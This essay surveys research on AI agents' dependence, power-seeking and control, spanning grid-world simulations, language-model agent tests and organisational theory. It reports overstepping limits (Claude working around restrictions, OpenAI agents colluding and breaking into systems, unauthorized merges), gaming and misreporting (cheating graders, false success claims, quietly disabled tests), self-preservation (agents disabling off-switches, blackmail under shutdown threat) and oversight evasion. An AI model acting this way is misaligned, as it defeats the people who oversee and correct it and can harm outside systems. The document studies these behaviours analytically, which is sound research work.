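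Researchers can make scores a better measure of collaboration by choosing suitable kitchen layouts. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) uses layouts where cooks need to collaborate to score highly, and avoids those that reward "independent solo routines". But such layouts are poorly suited to studying when agents prefer to work alone, because they discourage it.

### Separating the explanations

An experiment in Counter Circuit could separately vary how much agents explore passing and how reliable their partners are. Suppose an agent earns 10 if it passes onions and its partner uses them, 2 if the partner ignores them, and 6 if it cooks alone, whatever the partner does. Passing is then better than cooking alone if the partner uses the onions more than half the time. Researchers could train agents with scripted partners that use them 100%, 80% or 30% of the time, which makes passing worth 10,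 8.4 or 4.4 on average. To ensure that they practised passing, half the agents in each group would receive the interdependence reward early in training and then train without it.

If agents cook alone because they explored poorly, those that never received the extra reward should do so even with the perfect partner, while those that received it should keep passing to the 100% and 80% partners after it ends. If agents cook alone because their partners are unreliable, the early reward should make little lasting difference. With or without it, agents should pass to the 100% and 80% partners and cook alone with the 30% partner.

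The same design could test a dependence penalty. Passing has a D of 8 and cooking alone has a D of 0, so a penalty weight above 0.3 would make cooking alone the better choice with the 80% partner, and a weight above 0.5 would make it better even with the perfect partner. Suppose agents that had already practised passing went back to cooking alone with a perfect partner, but only when the penalty applied. Neither poor exploration nor an unreliable partner could explain that result.

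## Simulations that measure one agent's power over others

An agent can leave others worse off without working with them. For example, a robot parked in a doorway keeps the people behind it from getting out, whatever its goal. Researchers have studied such effects in small simulated grids using two measures. POWER is how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible goals, and empowerment is how much an agent's actions determine which future states come about.

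### POWER on a grid

Suppose an agent stands on a 3-by-3 grid. At each step it can stay where it is or move to a neighbouring cell, and each cell carries a random reward between 0 and 1. In the formula for POWER, γ sets how much later rewards count. When γ is close to 0, only the next step matters, so POWER is the best reward the agent can reach in one step, averaged over the random rewards. The agent can choose among three cells from a corner, four from the middle of an edge and five from the centre. The best of n such rewards averages n/(n + 1), so POWER is 0.75, 0.80 and 0.83 respectively.

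When an agent is far-sighted (γ close to 1), its POWER depends more on the distance to the best cell than on the number of exits. *Instrumental convergence* (Harris and simonsdsuo, 2022) measures POWER in a maze with 31 cells. Harris compared two junctions with the same number of exits. The agent might need ten steps to reach the best cell from one of them, but never more than seven from the other, which is more central. A short-sighted agent has about the same POWER at both, but a far-sighted one has more at the central junction. As γ rises, POWER therefore peaks at a few cells in the middle instead of at many scattered junctions. Harris suggests that several far-sighted agents might compete for those cells.

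How hard they would compete is less clear, because the differences in POWER can also shrink. On the 3-by-3 grid, every cell's POWER approaches 0.9 as γ approaches 1, since an agent that will spend almost all its time on the best cell loses very little by arriving two steps later.

### A human agent and an AI agent

The later experiments put two agents on the same grid, H for a human and A for an AI. The researchers first trained H to pursue each of many sampled goals while A moved at random. They then froze H's policies and trained A against them, so A could adapt fully to H but H could not adapt in return. They chose this order because they assumed a powerful AI would learn much faster than people do.

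Each goal assigned a random reward to every combination of H's position and A's position. The researchers sampled the two agents' goals in pairs, so that the goals in a pair could be identical, unrelated or partly similar. An agent's POWER at a given combination of positions was its average result over the sampled goals.

When H and A had identical goals, H benefited from A's freedom. On the 3-by-3 grid, H's POWER was 0.921 with A in the centre and H in a corner, and 0.914 with their positions swapped. H did slightly better when the more capable agent had the better position, even though this meant relying on it, so POWER doesn't always favour independence.

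When the two agents' goals were unrelated, positions that gave one agent more POWER tended to give the other less, with a correlation of about −0.5 on the small grid. The researchers then drew identical goals some of the time and unrelated goals otherwise. The correlation stayed negative until about 20% of the draws were identical.

In the maze, they tried short-sighted and far-sighted agents, with and without a rule against sharing a cell. The goals were always unrelated, and the correlation was always negative:

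| | Agents can share a cell | Agents cannot share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Banning shared cells brought the short-sighted agents' interests slightly closer together, because both had less POWER when they stood side by side and blocked each other's next step. It moved the far-sighted agents' interests further apart. A's POWER was highest when H was in a dead-end corridor and A was two steps away from being able to block the exit, and H's POWER was much lower in those positions. A's advantage appeared fairly abruptly once γ rose above about 0.9.

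A did not gain most by actually trapping H, though, because it had to stand at the mouth of the corridor to do so, which restricted its own movement. In reply to a reader, Harris pointed out that A preferred to keep its own options open but still valued being able to block H.

The negative correlations are surprising where the agents can share a cell, because neither can block the other. They arise because each agent's reward depends on where both agents stand, even though their goals are statistically unrelated. Whenever A moves, H faces a new set of rewards across the whole maze, as Harris and simonsdsuo explain. If each agent's reward depended only on its own position, neither could affect the other and the correlation would be zero.

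This may also explain why the corridor was useful to A. If A's reward depends on where H is, A gains from being able to keep H in a favourable place. This motive to control H doesn't come from the risk that H will fail to do its part in a shared task.

POWER also describes positions rather than behaviour. Nobody trained A to seek POWER, and a negative correlation does not mean that the agents fought over the middle of the maze. H's frozen policies probably exaggerate its losses, since a person who saw the exit closing could leave. The researchers call their results existence proofs, drawn from a few of the hundreds of experiments they ran. Gladstone AI, where they did the work, has released the code, so others can vary these assumptions.

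### Empowerment

Empowerment is the mutual information between an agent's actions and the states that follow. Suppose a person chooses at random among four directions, each leading to a different cell. Their next position shows which direction they chose, so their empowerment is 2 bits. If boxes block two of the directions, choosing either one leaves the person in place, and empowerment falls to 1.5 bits. It falls to zero if somebody holds the person still.

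A person can have many possible futures but no empowerment. For example, a passenger in a lift that stops at every floor in turn could end up anywhere in the building, but if the buttons are disconnected, pressing them makes no difference.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that the measure doesn't account for whether people can reach their goals. A prisoner who can arrange a chessboard in thousands of ways has high empowerment by this measure, even if the prisoner only wants to go home and can't.

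### Helping one person at another's expense

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies an AI assistant that serves one person in a space shared with another. A user and a bystander move around a 5-by-5 grid, each earning 1 point for reaching a goal, which then reappears somewhere else. Boxes and walls can block their way. The assistant can move boxes, and it learns to maximize the user's empowerment, estimated three steps ahead and summed over the episode, with no term for the bystander in its objective.

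After training, the researchers compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random. If it was lower, the assistant had disempowered the bystander.

Yang and colleagues also prove a theorem about when this happens. They call an action a trade-off if, compared with the random assistant's average action, it raises the user's present and future empowerment and lowers the bystander's by at least some amount δ. Let η be how much more often the trained assistant takes such actions than the random one does, added up over the states it visits. The bystander ends up disempowered if

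η × δ > the most the bystander can gain from everything else the assistant changes

For example, suppose the assistant takes six extra trade-off actions, each taking at least 0.5 bits from the bystander. If its other effects give back at most 2 bits, the bystander loses at least 1 bit overall. The theorem does little more than add up losses and gains, because it assumes that the losses are larger. It can't predict how often an assistant will choose trade-offs, so experiments are needed to measure this.

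The researchers generated 100 layouts for each of four levels of ability. They also trained a second kind of assistant to help the user reach its current goal instead of maximizing the user's empowerment. The table shows the percentage of layouts in which the bystander was worse off than with a random assistant. The standard errors are between 2 and 5 percentage points.

| What the assistant can do | Maximizes the user's empowerment | Pursues the user's goal |
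|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

More capable assistants sometimes did less harm. Among assistants that maximized empowerment, the rate of harm to the bystander fell significantly, from 56% to 31%, when they could move any box rather than only nearby ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that such an assistant has more ways to help the user, so it is less likely to pick one that hurts the bystander. The further fall to 27% is within the margin of error.

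The choice of objective mattered most when the assistant could freeze the bystander. An assistant pursuing the user's goal repeatedly froze the bystander when it tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues think the assistant was treating the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with its task. The other assistant assumed that the bystander would move at random when it estimated empowerment, so it had less reason to suppress those movements. Both explanations are hypotheses that the researchers did not test separately.

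Less drastic abilities could also harm the bystander. An assistant that could push boxes but not pull them ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of an episode. In another layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner by a box, and an assistant that could have moved the box left it in place because the user's goal never appeared in that corner.

The overall rates range from 27% to 96%, but the researchers count any loss, however small. An assistant with no systematic effect on the bystander might therefore leave the bystander worse off than the random assistant would in about half the layouts, by chance. Against that baseline, 96% is strong evidence of harm, rates between 43% and 61% are hard to interpret, and 27% suggests that the bystander usually did no worse. The layouts may also push the rates up, because the user starts hemmed in by boxes and the researchers kept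 the remaining boxes off the bystander's path, which leaves more room to help the user than the bystander.

Freezing the bystander is still a clear case of control, and the assistant learned it without any penalty for dependence. The bystander wasn't a partner, but the user's success depended on the bystander staying out of the way. If a designer counted this as dependence on the bystander and penalized it, the assistant would have another reason to freeze the bystander.

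### Counting the bystander too

One remedy is to include the bystander's empowerment in the assistant's objective. Yang and colleagues tested this in 110 layouts where agents had to fetch a key before entering a goal. An assistant that maximized only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. Maximizing the sum of both people's empowerment left the bystander better off in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander earned more reward, but the user earned less. The assistant also has to know what actions each bystander can take, which becomes harder in a crowd.

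The sum of people's power doesn't depend on how that power is divided among them. Heitzig and Potham propose an objective that gives more weight to people with less power. To measure a person's power, they start with the probability that the person will reach each of many possible goals, with later success counting for less. They square these probabilities, add them up and take the logarithm to base 2. Someone who can reliably reach either of two goals has 1 bit of power, while someone with a 50% chance of reaching each of four goals has 0 bits, so reliability counts for more than variety.

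Heitzig and Potham combine several people's power with a formula that gives more weight to people who have less power. In a simple version, total power is −log₂ of the sum of 2^(−each person's power). Two people with 2 bits each have a total of 1, while two people with 3 bits and 1 bit have a total of 0.68. An assistant that maximized the plain sum of their bits would rank these cases equally, because both add up to 4.

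Heitzig and Potham argue that an AI with their objective would follow orders, accept correction and avoid irreversible changes. They also expect it to protect itself from harm and disempowerment. Even an objective defined entirely in terms of human power may therefore give an AI a reason to preserve its own power. Their paper supports these predictions with theory and simple worked cases rather than trained agents.

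### Penalizing changes in an agent's own abilities

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) limits how much an agent changes its own ability to pursue other goals, rather than measuring what people can do. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, designed it for cases where the designer has specified the wrong reward. An agent that stays able to pursue many goals will probably stay able to pursue the right one, so the designer can correct the mistake later.

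The designer picks a set of auxiliary goals, often at random. For each goal i, Qᵢ(a) is the most the agent could achieve if it took action a now and then pursued that goal. The agent's reward for an action becomes

task reward − L × (sum of |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(do nothing)|) / (sum of Qᵢ(do nothing))

Here L is the weight of the penalty. The vertical bars mean that gains in ability count just as much as losses.

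One of the original tests shows why the penalty has to cover gains in ability as well as losses. An agent on a grid would be shut down after two steps unless it disabled its off-switch. A version of AUP that penalized only losses disabled the switch, because staying on increased its ability to pursue almost every goal. Full AUP left the switch alone and so did not finish its task. It also avoided the harmful side effects in the other four tests, which included pushing a crate irretrievably into a corner and bumping into a person. An ordinary learning agent failed three of the five tests.

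The agent also had to look far enough ahead. A simpler version of AUP compared actions only one step ahead, when shutdown hadn't happened yet whether or not the agent disabled the switch. With γ = 0.996 and an auxiliary goal of staying on, its penalty for disabling the switch would have been 1 instead of about 250. This version disabled the switch unless L was above 1, and at that weight an agent would never finish any task that ends at a goal.

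*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested the same approach in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states, and found that it worked fairly well. The agent earned points for building or removing patterns of cells, and its side effects were measured by how much it disturbed other patterns that did not affect its reward. With a single learned auxiliary goal, AUP caused 28% to about 75% as many side effects as an ordinary agent, depending on the task. It earned more reward than the ordinary agent on two of the four tasks, about the same on one and less on the other. With a much heavier penalty, it stopped moving. The agents were tested in the environments they had trained in, and none of the tasks included another agent with goals of its own.

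Overman and Bayati (2026) argue in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* that the original method requires the agent to work out the best policy for every auxiliary goal, gives no principled way to choose L, and offers no guarantee about how often harm will occur. Heitzig and Potham object that it measures the agent's abilities rather than people's. Yang and colleagues similarly argue that bystanders may lose their influence over events while the agent can still do everything it could before.

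### Whether AUP would penalize harmless self-reliance

Under the formula, AUP penalizes an agent for becoming more capable, even if nobody is harmed. Suppose a robot has nine auxiliary goals, each worth 1. It can reach four alone and three more with a partner that works 80% of the time. The last two also require the partner, which refuses to help with them. If the robot does nothing, the goals within its reach have an expected value of 4 + 3 × 0.8 = 6.4. The table uses L = 0.67, the default weight in the grid tests, and ignores delays.

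| What the robot does | What it could achieve afterwards | AUP penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Helps the partner become 98% reliable | 6.94 | 0.06 |
| Learns to do the partner's work itself | 7.00 | 0.06 |
| Takes control of the partner, now 98% reliable | 8.90 | 0.26 |
| Breaks with the partner for good | 4.00 | 0.25 |

The penalty for self-reliance is small here because the robot could already achieve most of the same things through its partner. If the partner never failed, there would be no penalty. But if the robot had no partner, learning the same skills would raise what it could achieve from 4 to 7 and incur a penalty of 0.50, almost twice the penalty in the table for taking control of the partner. AUP therefore penalizes harmless self-reliance most when it gives the agent abilities that it couldn't get from anyone else.

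None of the objectives in these experiments, including AUP, penalizes dependence, but the example shows how AUP might counteract such a penalty. Suppose the robot's actual task is worth 1 and needs the partner, so D is 1. Helping the partner and taking control of it both make the task 18 percentage points more likely to succeed. With a dependence penalty alone, taking control scores higher than helping at any positive weight. With AUP as well, taking control scores higher only if the dependence penalty's weight is above about 0.2. If the robot can learn to do the work itself, learning to do so scores higher than taking control at every weight.

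This protection depends on the choice of auxiliary goals. AUP penalizes control more than help only because two of those goals are things the partner would refuse to do. Without them, AUP would penalize control and help equally, and even the lightest dependence penalty would again favour control.

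## Tests and incidents involving language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model decides what to do next, such as running a command, filling in a form or messaging another agent. The agents in the grid worlds and kitchens learned from rewards alone, but a language model has also learned from a vast amount of human writing, and testers describe the situation to it in words. If an agent hoards food after reading that it is starving, it may be doing so only because the prompt suggested it.

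### A simulated struggle for energy

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed agents based on eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on a 30-by-30 grid with scattered energy sources. An agent used 1 unit of energy per step if it stayed put and 2 if it moved, and it died when its energy ran out. It could collect energy, send messages, give energy away, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy.

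The prompt set no goal, not even survival, but it did tell agents that they would die without energy and that they could kill others to get more. Masumori and Ikegami also tried milder wording, such as "attack" without "kill", and saw similar behaviour.

In a version of the simulation with two energy-rich areas, GPT-4.1-mini agents mostly settled down once they had plenty of energy and the population had reached its limit, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring. So not all agents gathered more than enough energy, even in a world built around it.

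In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no other energy on the grid. Masumori and Ikegami ran this test with the ordinary prompt, then again with an added sentence telling each agent it was a player in a simulation game. The table shows the percentage of trials with an attack or a gift of energy.

| Model | Attack, ordinary prompt | Attack, "game" prompt | Gift, ordinary prompt | Gift, "game" prompt |
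|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83 | 17 | 0 | 17 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 83 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, so there were probably only six trials of each kind. GPT-4o would then have attacked in five of six trials with one prompt and in one of six with the other. If the extra sentence had no effect, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

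Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o attacked less when the prompt called the setting a game because its usual attacks reflect a genuine survival instinct rather than strategic play. The result fits the opposite reading at least as well, because if one sentence about the setting removes most of the attacks, the agents may have been continuing the kind of story the prompt seemed to begin.

The attacks are also poor evidence about dependence, because the two agents had no joint task and killing the other was a way to take its energy, not to replace an unreliable partner. One transcript is more relevant, because in it an agent noted that the other hadn't answered its message and reasoned that an attack "may be the only way to survive". Researchers would have to compare trials in which the other agent answers with trials in which it doesn't to find out whether the lack of a reply mattered.

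A further test did give the agents a task, to collect treasure to the north within 20 steps. Its prompt warned that an agent that stepped on poison would soon die. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku always complied when the path was safe, but only a third of the time when poison lay in the way. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied either way. The agents that turned back may have valued survival for itself, or merely expected to die before reaching the treasure.

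### A benchmark of instrumental goals

InstrumentalEval, which He and colleagues released in 2025, tests models for the goals that instrumental convergence predicts. Its 76 tasks give a model chances to evade shutdown, hack into computers, run copies of itself, hide unwanted behaviour, pretend to share its developers' aims or deceive people. A second model judges whether each answer contains reasoning of this kind. The score therefore reflects what the model writes, which it might never act on.

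*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) used the benchmark to follow a small open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its later training. The model learned first from example answers, then from comparisons between better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as math and coding problems. If rewarding a model for reaching goals steadily increased its power-seeking, its score should have kept rising in the last stage.

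Instead, the share of answers in which the judge found such reasoning rose from 25% after the first stage to 38% after the second and 46% early in the third, then fell to 12% at the end. In a larger version of the model, which Alparslan and colleagues tested only after the first stage and at the end, the share fell from 36% to 22%. They suggest that this kind of training narrows a model towards reasoning that passes the checks, and may not create the open-ended pressure that broader reinforcement learning could.

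The height of the peak is doubtful. A second judge who read the same answers agreed with the first on only 55% of them at the peak, when chance alone would produce agreement on about half. The judges agreed on 88% at the end, but they would also have done so if the second judge had found no such reasoning at all. The evidence for an overall decline is somewhat stronger. The first judge found this reasoning on 13 tasks after the first stage but not at the end, and the reverse on only 3.

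Alparslan and colleagues classed 41 of the 76 prompts as harmful in tone and 44 as presenting humans as an obstacle. But the model received the same prompts at every stage, so their wording alone can't explain the rise and fall. The six categories cover escape from oversight but not reliance on a partner, so the benchmark tests power-seeking in general.

### Working together and working alone

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 652 ordinary programming jobs written for 12 open-source software libraries. The jobs didn't involve death, and the only scarcity was a cap of 100 actions per agent. In each job, two agents had to add different features to the same program. Each saw only its own assignment and worked on its own copy, but could message the other at any time. The researchers then merged the two sets of changes and tested both features. For comparison, they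 had a single agent add both.

Pairs of agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25% of jobs, roughly half as often as one agent working alone. Agents ignored direct questions, sent messages too late to be useful, broke promises and overwrote each other's work. Messaging reduced conflicts between the two agents' changes but didn't make the pairs more successful. Agents occasionally divided up roles or negotiated, which often led to success.

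The agents couldn't choose whether to have a partner, so these results don't show whether they preferred working alone. Such a preference would also be hard to interpret here. An agent that cared only about finishing would work alone even without a dependence penalty, because its chance of success was 50% alone and 25% with a partner. A test for aversion to dependence would have to offer the choice on jobs where a pair does better than one agent.

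All five models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and the gap may have narrowed since. For example, the programs Claude Fable 5.1 wrote for Overcooked coordinated well with programs from separate runs.

### Working around restrictions

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude took actions it should not have taken on real computer systems. It submitted a sensitive form, ran commands on a server, reached data that required an access token or a fee, and got around limits on one of its own tools. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal impact.

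Most of the cases were forms of what Anthropic calls persistence, in which Claude can't complete a task as given and "works around a restriction instead of stopping", according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

A restriction makes an agent dependent on whoever can lift it. If a file costs money, for example, an agent needs someone to pay for it. An agent that gets the file another way no longer needs that person, so its actions don't show whether it wanted the file or wanted to avoid asking. Stopping to ask would have been a form of deference, and in the off-switch game an agent defers only when it expects people's judgement to improve the result.

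On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent sample tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it filled in a form saying it might have information about a case. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records and never reached the police. Claude seems to have carried out its invented task without regard for the consequences, and there was no partner or supervisor whose help it was trying to do without.

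*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) gives a rough estimate of how often agents behave this way, which a collection of incidents can't show. In 8,600 real coding sessions, severe evasion of monitoring and severe overstatement of success each appeared in around 2%. Some agents merged changes into the main version of a program without permission or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. Both actions let an agent avoid relying on a reviewer, but they also let it finish the job sooner.

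Rates from safety tests could be misleading. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in similar real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions shifted the results in opposite directions. An agent that gets around a barrier in a test may therefore have misunderstood what the testers wanted.

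Anthropic considers its October cases much less severe than the incidents during cybersecurity exercises that it reported in July and September. In those earlier incidents, Anthropic found that Claude's actions were misaligned but that it kept trying to solve the assigned exercise, except when it tried to end the task. Each incident involved a single copy of Claude, apparently because the exercises were set up that way. Claude made no attempt to coordinate with other agents or hide what it had done.

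Alibaba's ROME, an agent that writes software and does other work on computers, reportedly diverted computing power during its training. If the reports are right, this is a more direct example of gathering resources than anything Claude did, because computing power is useful for many goals. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes training in which ROME acted in isolated environments with restricted network access and received a score for each attempt. Such a score can encourage an agent to use whatever helps it succeed, even if it doesn't reward independence itself.

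If ROME used the diverted computing power for its assigned task, pressure to finish would be enough to explain the diversion. That explanation would be weaker if the computing power went to something unrelated, but the diversion still wouldn't show that ROME was trying to replace a partner.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that should have been working separately on cybersecurity tests communicated without permission and broke into systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents came to rely more on one another, rather than becoming isolated, as they escaped people's control.

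### Four explanations

Much of this behaviour is consistent with pressure to finish the task. Before the July incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 (22%) of the 898 tasks in the test involved, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The agents rarely gave up, even when a task seemed impossible, and some took greater risks as they spent more effort on a task.

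An agent may also be pursuing a high score rather than the task itself. OpenAI names cheating for reward as a primary driver of the incident. Most of the agents had already obtained the expected answer by cheating, but they believed the grader would also check how they had found it. They carried on for days to satisfy a check that the grader didn't make. Related forms of cheating had become more common during earlier training, which had reinforced them.

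Imitation of human writing explains some of the behaviour in staged tests better than an effort to reduce dependence on others does. In Anthropic's 2025 experiments, a model that learned it faced shutdown sometimes resorted to blackmail, so the scenario introduced the question of survival. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic now believes the behaviour came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and intent on preserving itself, and reports having eliminated it in newer models. Masumori and Ikegami similarly attribute their agents' behaviour to survival strategies found throughout human writing.

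These causes can combine. A model might learn about a shortcut from text, be rewarded for shortcuts in training, and take one when a task is too hard.

Of the possible explanations, a wish to depend less on others has the least support. The OpenAI agents divided up the work, asked one another for help and waited when one of them told the others to. OpenAI believes that their unauthorized communication grew out of training that allowed agents to work as a team. In other case studies, Anthropic describes models disobeying a user's instructions in order to protect another model, which is also hard to reconcile with a general aversion to relying on others.

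The July incident offers some support for instrumental convergence. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting information, access and credentials that might be useful to the group. But they collected these resources for broad use and to share with their partners, not to become independent of them.

### Telling the explanations apart

Developers usually have a transcript of what an agent read, wrote and did. They can change one detail of it and let the agent continue from the same point. Anthropic did this after one of its cybersecurity incidents, giving Claude Mythos 5 more reason to think the systems it was attacking were real. The model recognized that real harm was more likely but still attacked, so mistaking real systems for an exercise can't fully explain the attack.

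Similar reruns could separate the four explanations:

| Explanation | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure to finish | Let the agent report that the task is impossible, at no loss | Fewer workarounds |
| Reward for high scores | Tell the agent that a particular workaround will earn nothing | It drops that workaround but keeps others that still score |
| Imitation of text | Keep the facts but remove wording that recalls stories of survival or rogue AI | Fewer attacks, threats or escape attempts |
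| A wish to depend less on others | Give the agent a partner that it knows will always help | It still spends effort on replacing the partner |

The last of these is informative because, as the earlier calculation showed, an agent without a dependence penalty would not sacrifice anything to replace a partner that never fails. Suppose an agent needs one figure from a colleague that always answers correctly and at once, but could also spend an hour copying the colleague's whole database. If it only wanted to finish the task, it would ask for the figure and stop. The task would have to be its last, though, because an agent that expected to ask a hundred more questions might copy the database to save time.

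Agents' written reasoning can help identify their motives, but it isn't enough by itself. In Zhang's coding sessions, some agents reasoned that they shouldn't disable a test and then quietly disabled it. A stated reason is more convincing if the behaviour changes when researchers remove that reason and rerun the task.

Developers could use training records to see when a habit appeared and whether it earned reward. OpenAI found that cheating and unauthorized communication increased during training that contributed to the model behind most of the July activity. If an agent began avoiding its partners, developers could check the records to see whether the change followed repeated failures by those partners or the introduction of a penalty for dependence.

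Anthropic now uses an automated classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. This prevents harm and records attempts that might otherwise have gone unnoticed. But it also cuts the transcript short, so it doesn't show whether the agent would have asked for help, looked for another way around or given up.

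## How organisations reduce their dependence on one another

A company can buy a supplier it depends on, whereas a unit in StarCraft cannot take over a teammate. The company can also find another supplier, sign a longer contract, make the part itself or drop the product that needs it. Researchers have studied these choices for more than sixty years. Companies' objectives contain no explicit penalty for dependence, so the studies can't show what such a penalty would do. They do show how often dependence and control occur together when other remedies are available.

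### Power and dependence

Emerson (1962) argued in *Power-Dependence Relations* that power belongs to a relationship rather than to a person, since someone who dominates one acquaintance may give way to another. Party A's dependence on party B rises with how much A wants something B can provide, and falls with how easily A could get it elsewhere. A's power over B is the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, and Emerson's central claim is that this power equals B's dependence on A.

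Emerson describes two children who have only each other to play with. When a third child moves into the neighbourhood and befriends one of them, the child with the new friend can play without the other and gradually comes to dominate, even if neither of them plans or understands this.

Businesses can also depend on each other unequally. Suppose a bakery would lose 8 units of money a week if its mill stopped supplying flour, while the mill would lose 2 if the bakery stopped buying. Their mutual dependence is the sum, 10, and their power imbalance is the difference, 6. The mill could raise its price quite far before the bakery stopped buying. If each would lose 5, the imbalance would be zero, but their mutual dependence would still be 10, so each could put a lot of pressure on the other.

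Emerson describes four changes that restore balance. The table applies them to the bakery, with invented numbers.

| What the bakery does | Emerson's term | Bakery's dependence on the mill | Mill's dependence on the bakery | Mutual dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Bakes less and sells more coffee | Withdrawal | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Finds a second mill | Extension of the network | 2 | 2 | 4 |
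| Prints the mill's name on every loaf | Giving status | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Bargains jointly with the mill's other customers | Coalition | 8 | 8 | 16 |

If a designer penalized a bakery for its own dependence, the bakery would gain only from selling coffee or finding a second mill. If the designer penalized the power imbalance instead, all four changes would score equally well, including the two that make the mill depend more on the bakery. An AI agent given this second penalty could improve its score by making the people it works with need it more.

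Emerson's dependence also differs from D because it concerns a single relationship, so a second mill lowers it. The field studies mostly follow Emerson, which means a company with many suppliers can count as fairly independent even if it would have to close without suppliers.

The weaker side may also become less bothered by the other's demands, which Emerson calls cost reduction. This makes the relationship more comfortable but doesn't change the imbalance. Two experiments gave Emerson's theory some early support. People conformed more to a group when they cared more about what it offered, and less when other groups accepted them.

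### Which activities a company brings inside

Organisations, unlike playmates, can also take over the party they depend on, an option that Emerson's list does not include. The organisation theorist James Thompson took up this option in *Organizations in Action* (1967), starting from three ways in which the parts of an organisation rely on one another. Two branches of a bank rarely deal with each other, but heavy losses at one can bring down both (pooled interdependence). An assembly plant can't work until a parts factory delivers, just as a cook in Overcooked can't use an onion that nobody has passed (sequential interdependence). An airline's flight crews need aircraft that the maintenance department has repaired, and they send back aircraft that need repair (reciprocal interdependence). Standard rules are enough to coordinate the bank's branches. The two factories need a schedule, and the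 airline's departments have to keep adjusting to each other.

Thompson argued that organisations try to take over activities that could halt their main work if outsiders controlled them. An assembly plant might begin by storing parts, which Thompson called buffering. A week's stock is little help in a month-long strike, so the plant's owner might then buy the parts factory. The plant needs electricity just as badly, but the owner would probably not buy the local power station if the supply had always been reliable. An owner penalised for dependence (D) would have a reason to buy it even then.

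Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik combined these ideas in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), the main statement of resource dependence theory. In their view, an organisation has to satisfy others that control what it needs, while its managers try to keep their freedom to decide. The demands on it often conflict. For example, a hospital's insurers may want lower costs while its doctors want better equipment.

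In *More than a Metaphor*, Wry, Cobb and Aldrich (2013) consider these conflicting demands the theory's most distinctive insight, and one that researchers have widely neglected. They examined every article in 29 leading journals that cited the book between 1978 and 2011, and found that the vast majority mentioned it only in passing. The book's fame is therefore a poor guide to how much the theory has been tested. They note, however, that studies have largely supported the theory's main hypotheses about mergers, alliances and shared directors.

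The textbook chapter *How Do Organizations Manage Their Relations with Other Organizations?* illustrates some of the options with General Motors (GM) and Fisher Body, which made GM's car bodies. GM could have developed other suppliers, or invited a Fisher executive onto its board in the hope that the executive would be sympathetic to its concerns. It eventually bought Fisher. Companies can also form an alliance, in which they coordinate some activities or share knowledge, or set up a joint venture, a new company that they own together. They can grow to gain bargaining power, join a trade association or lobby the government.

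Pfeffer and Salancik expected managers to choose the least constraining option that would work and to merge only as a last resort. Every arrangement that makes a partner more predictable also reduces the organisation's discretion. A company that buys its supplier has a steadier supply of parts, but it also has a factory to run and can't easily switch to a cheaper source.

### Two explanations for the same merger

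Transaction cost economics explains GM's purchase as a way to save money. When a supplier builds a machine that is useful only for one customer's parts, the customer can demand a lower price because the machine is worth little to anyone else. The supplier can also threaten to stop deliveries, because nobody else has such a machine. This is called the hold-up problem. Since a contract can't cover every dispute in advance, it may be cheaper for one company to own both businesses.

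Resource dependence theorists accept that such conflicts happen but doubt that efficiency decides the outcome. Pfeffer later wrote that organisations often act "regardless of considerations of profit or efficiency". A merger might give managers a more stable environment even if it loses money.

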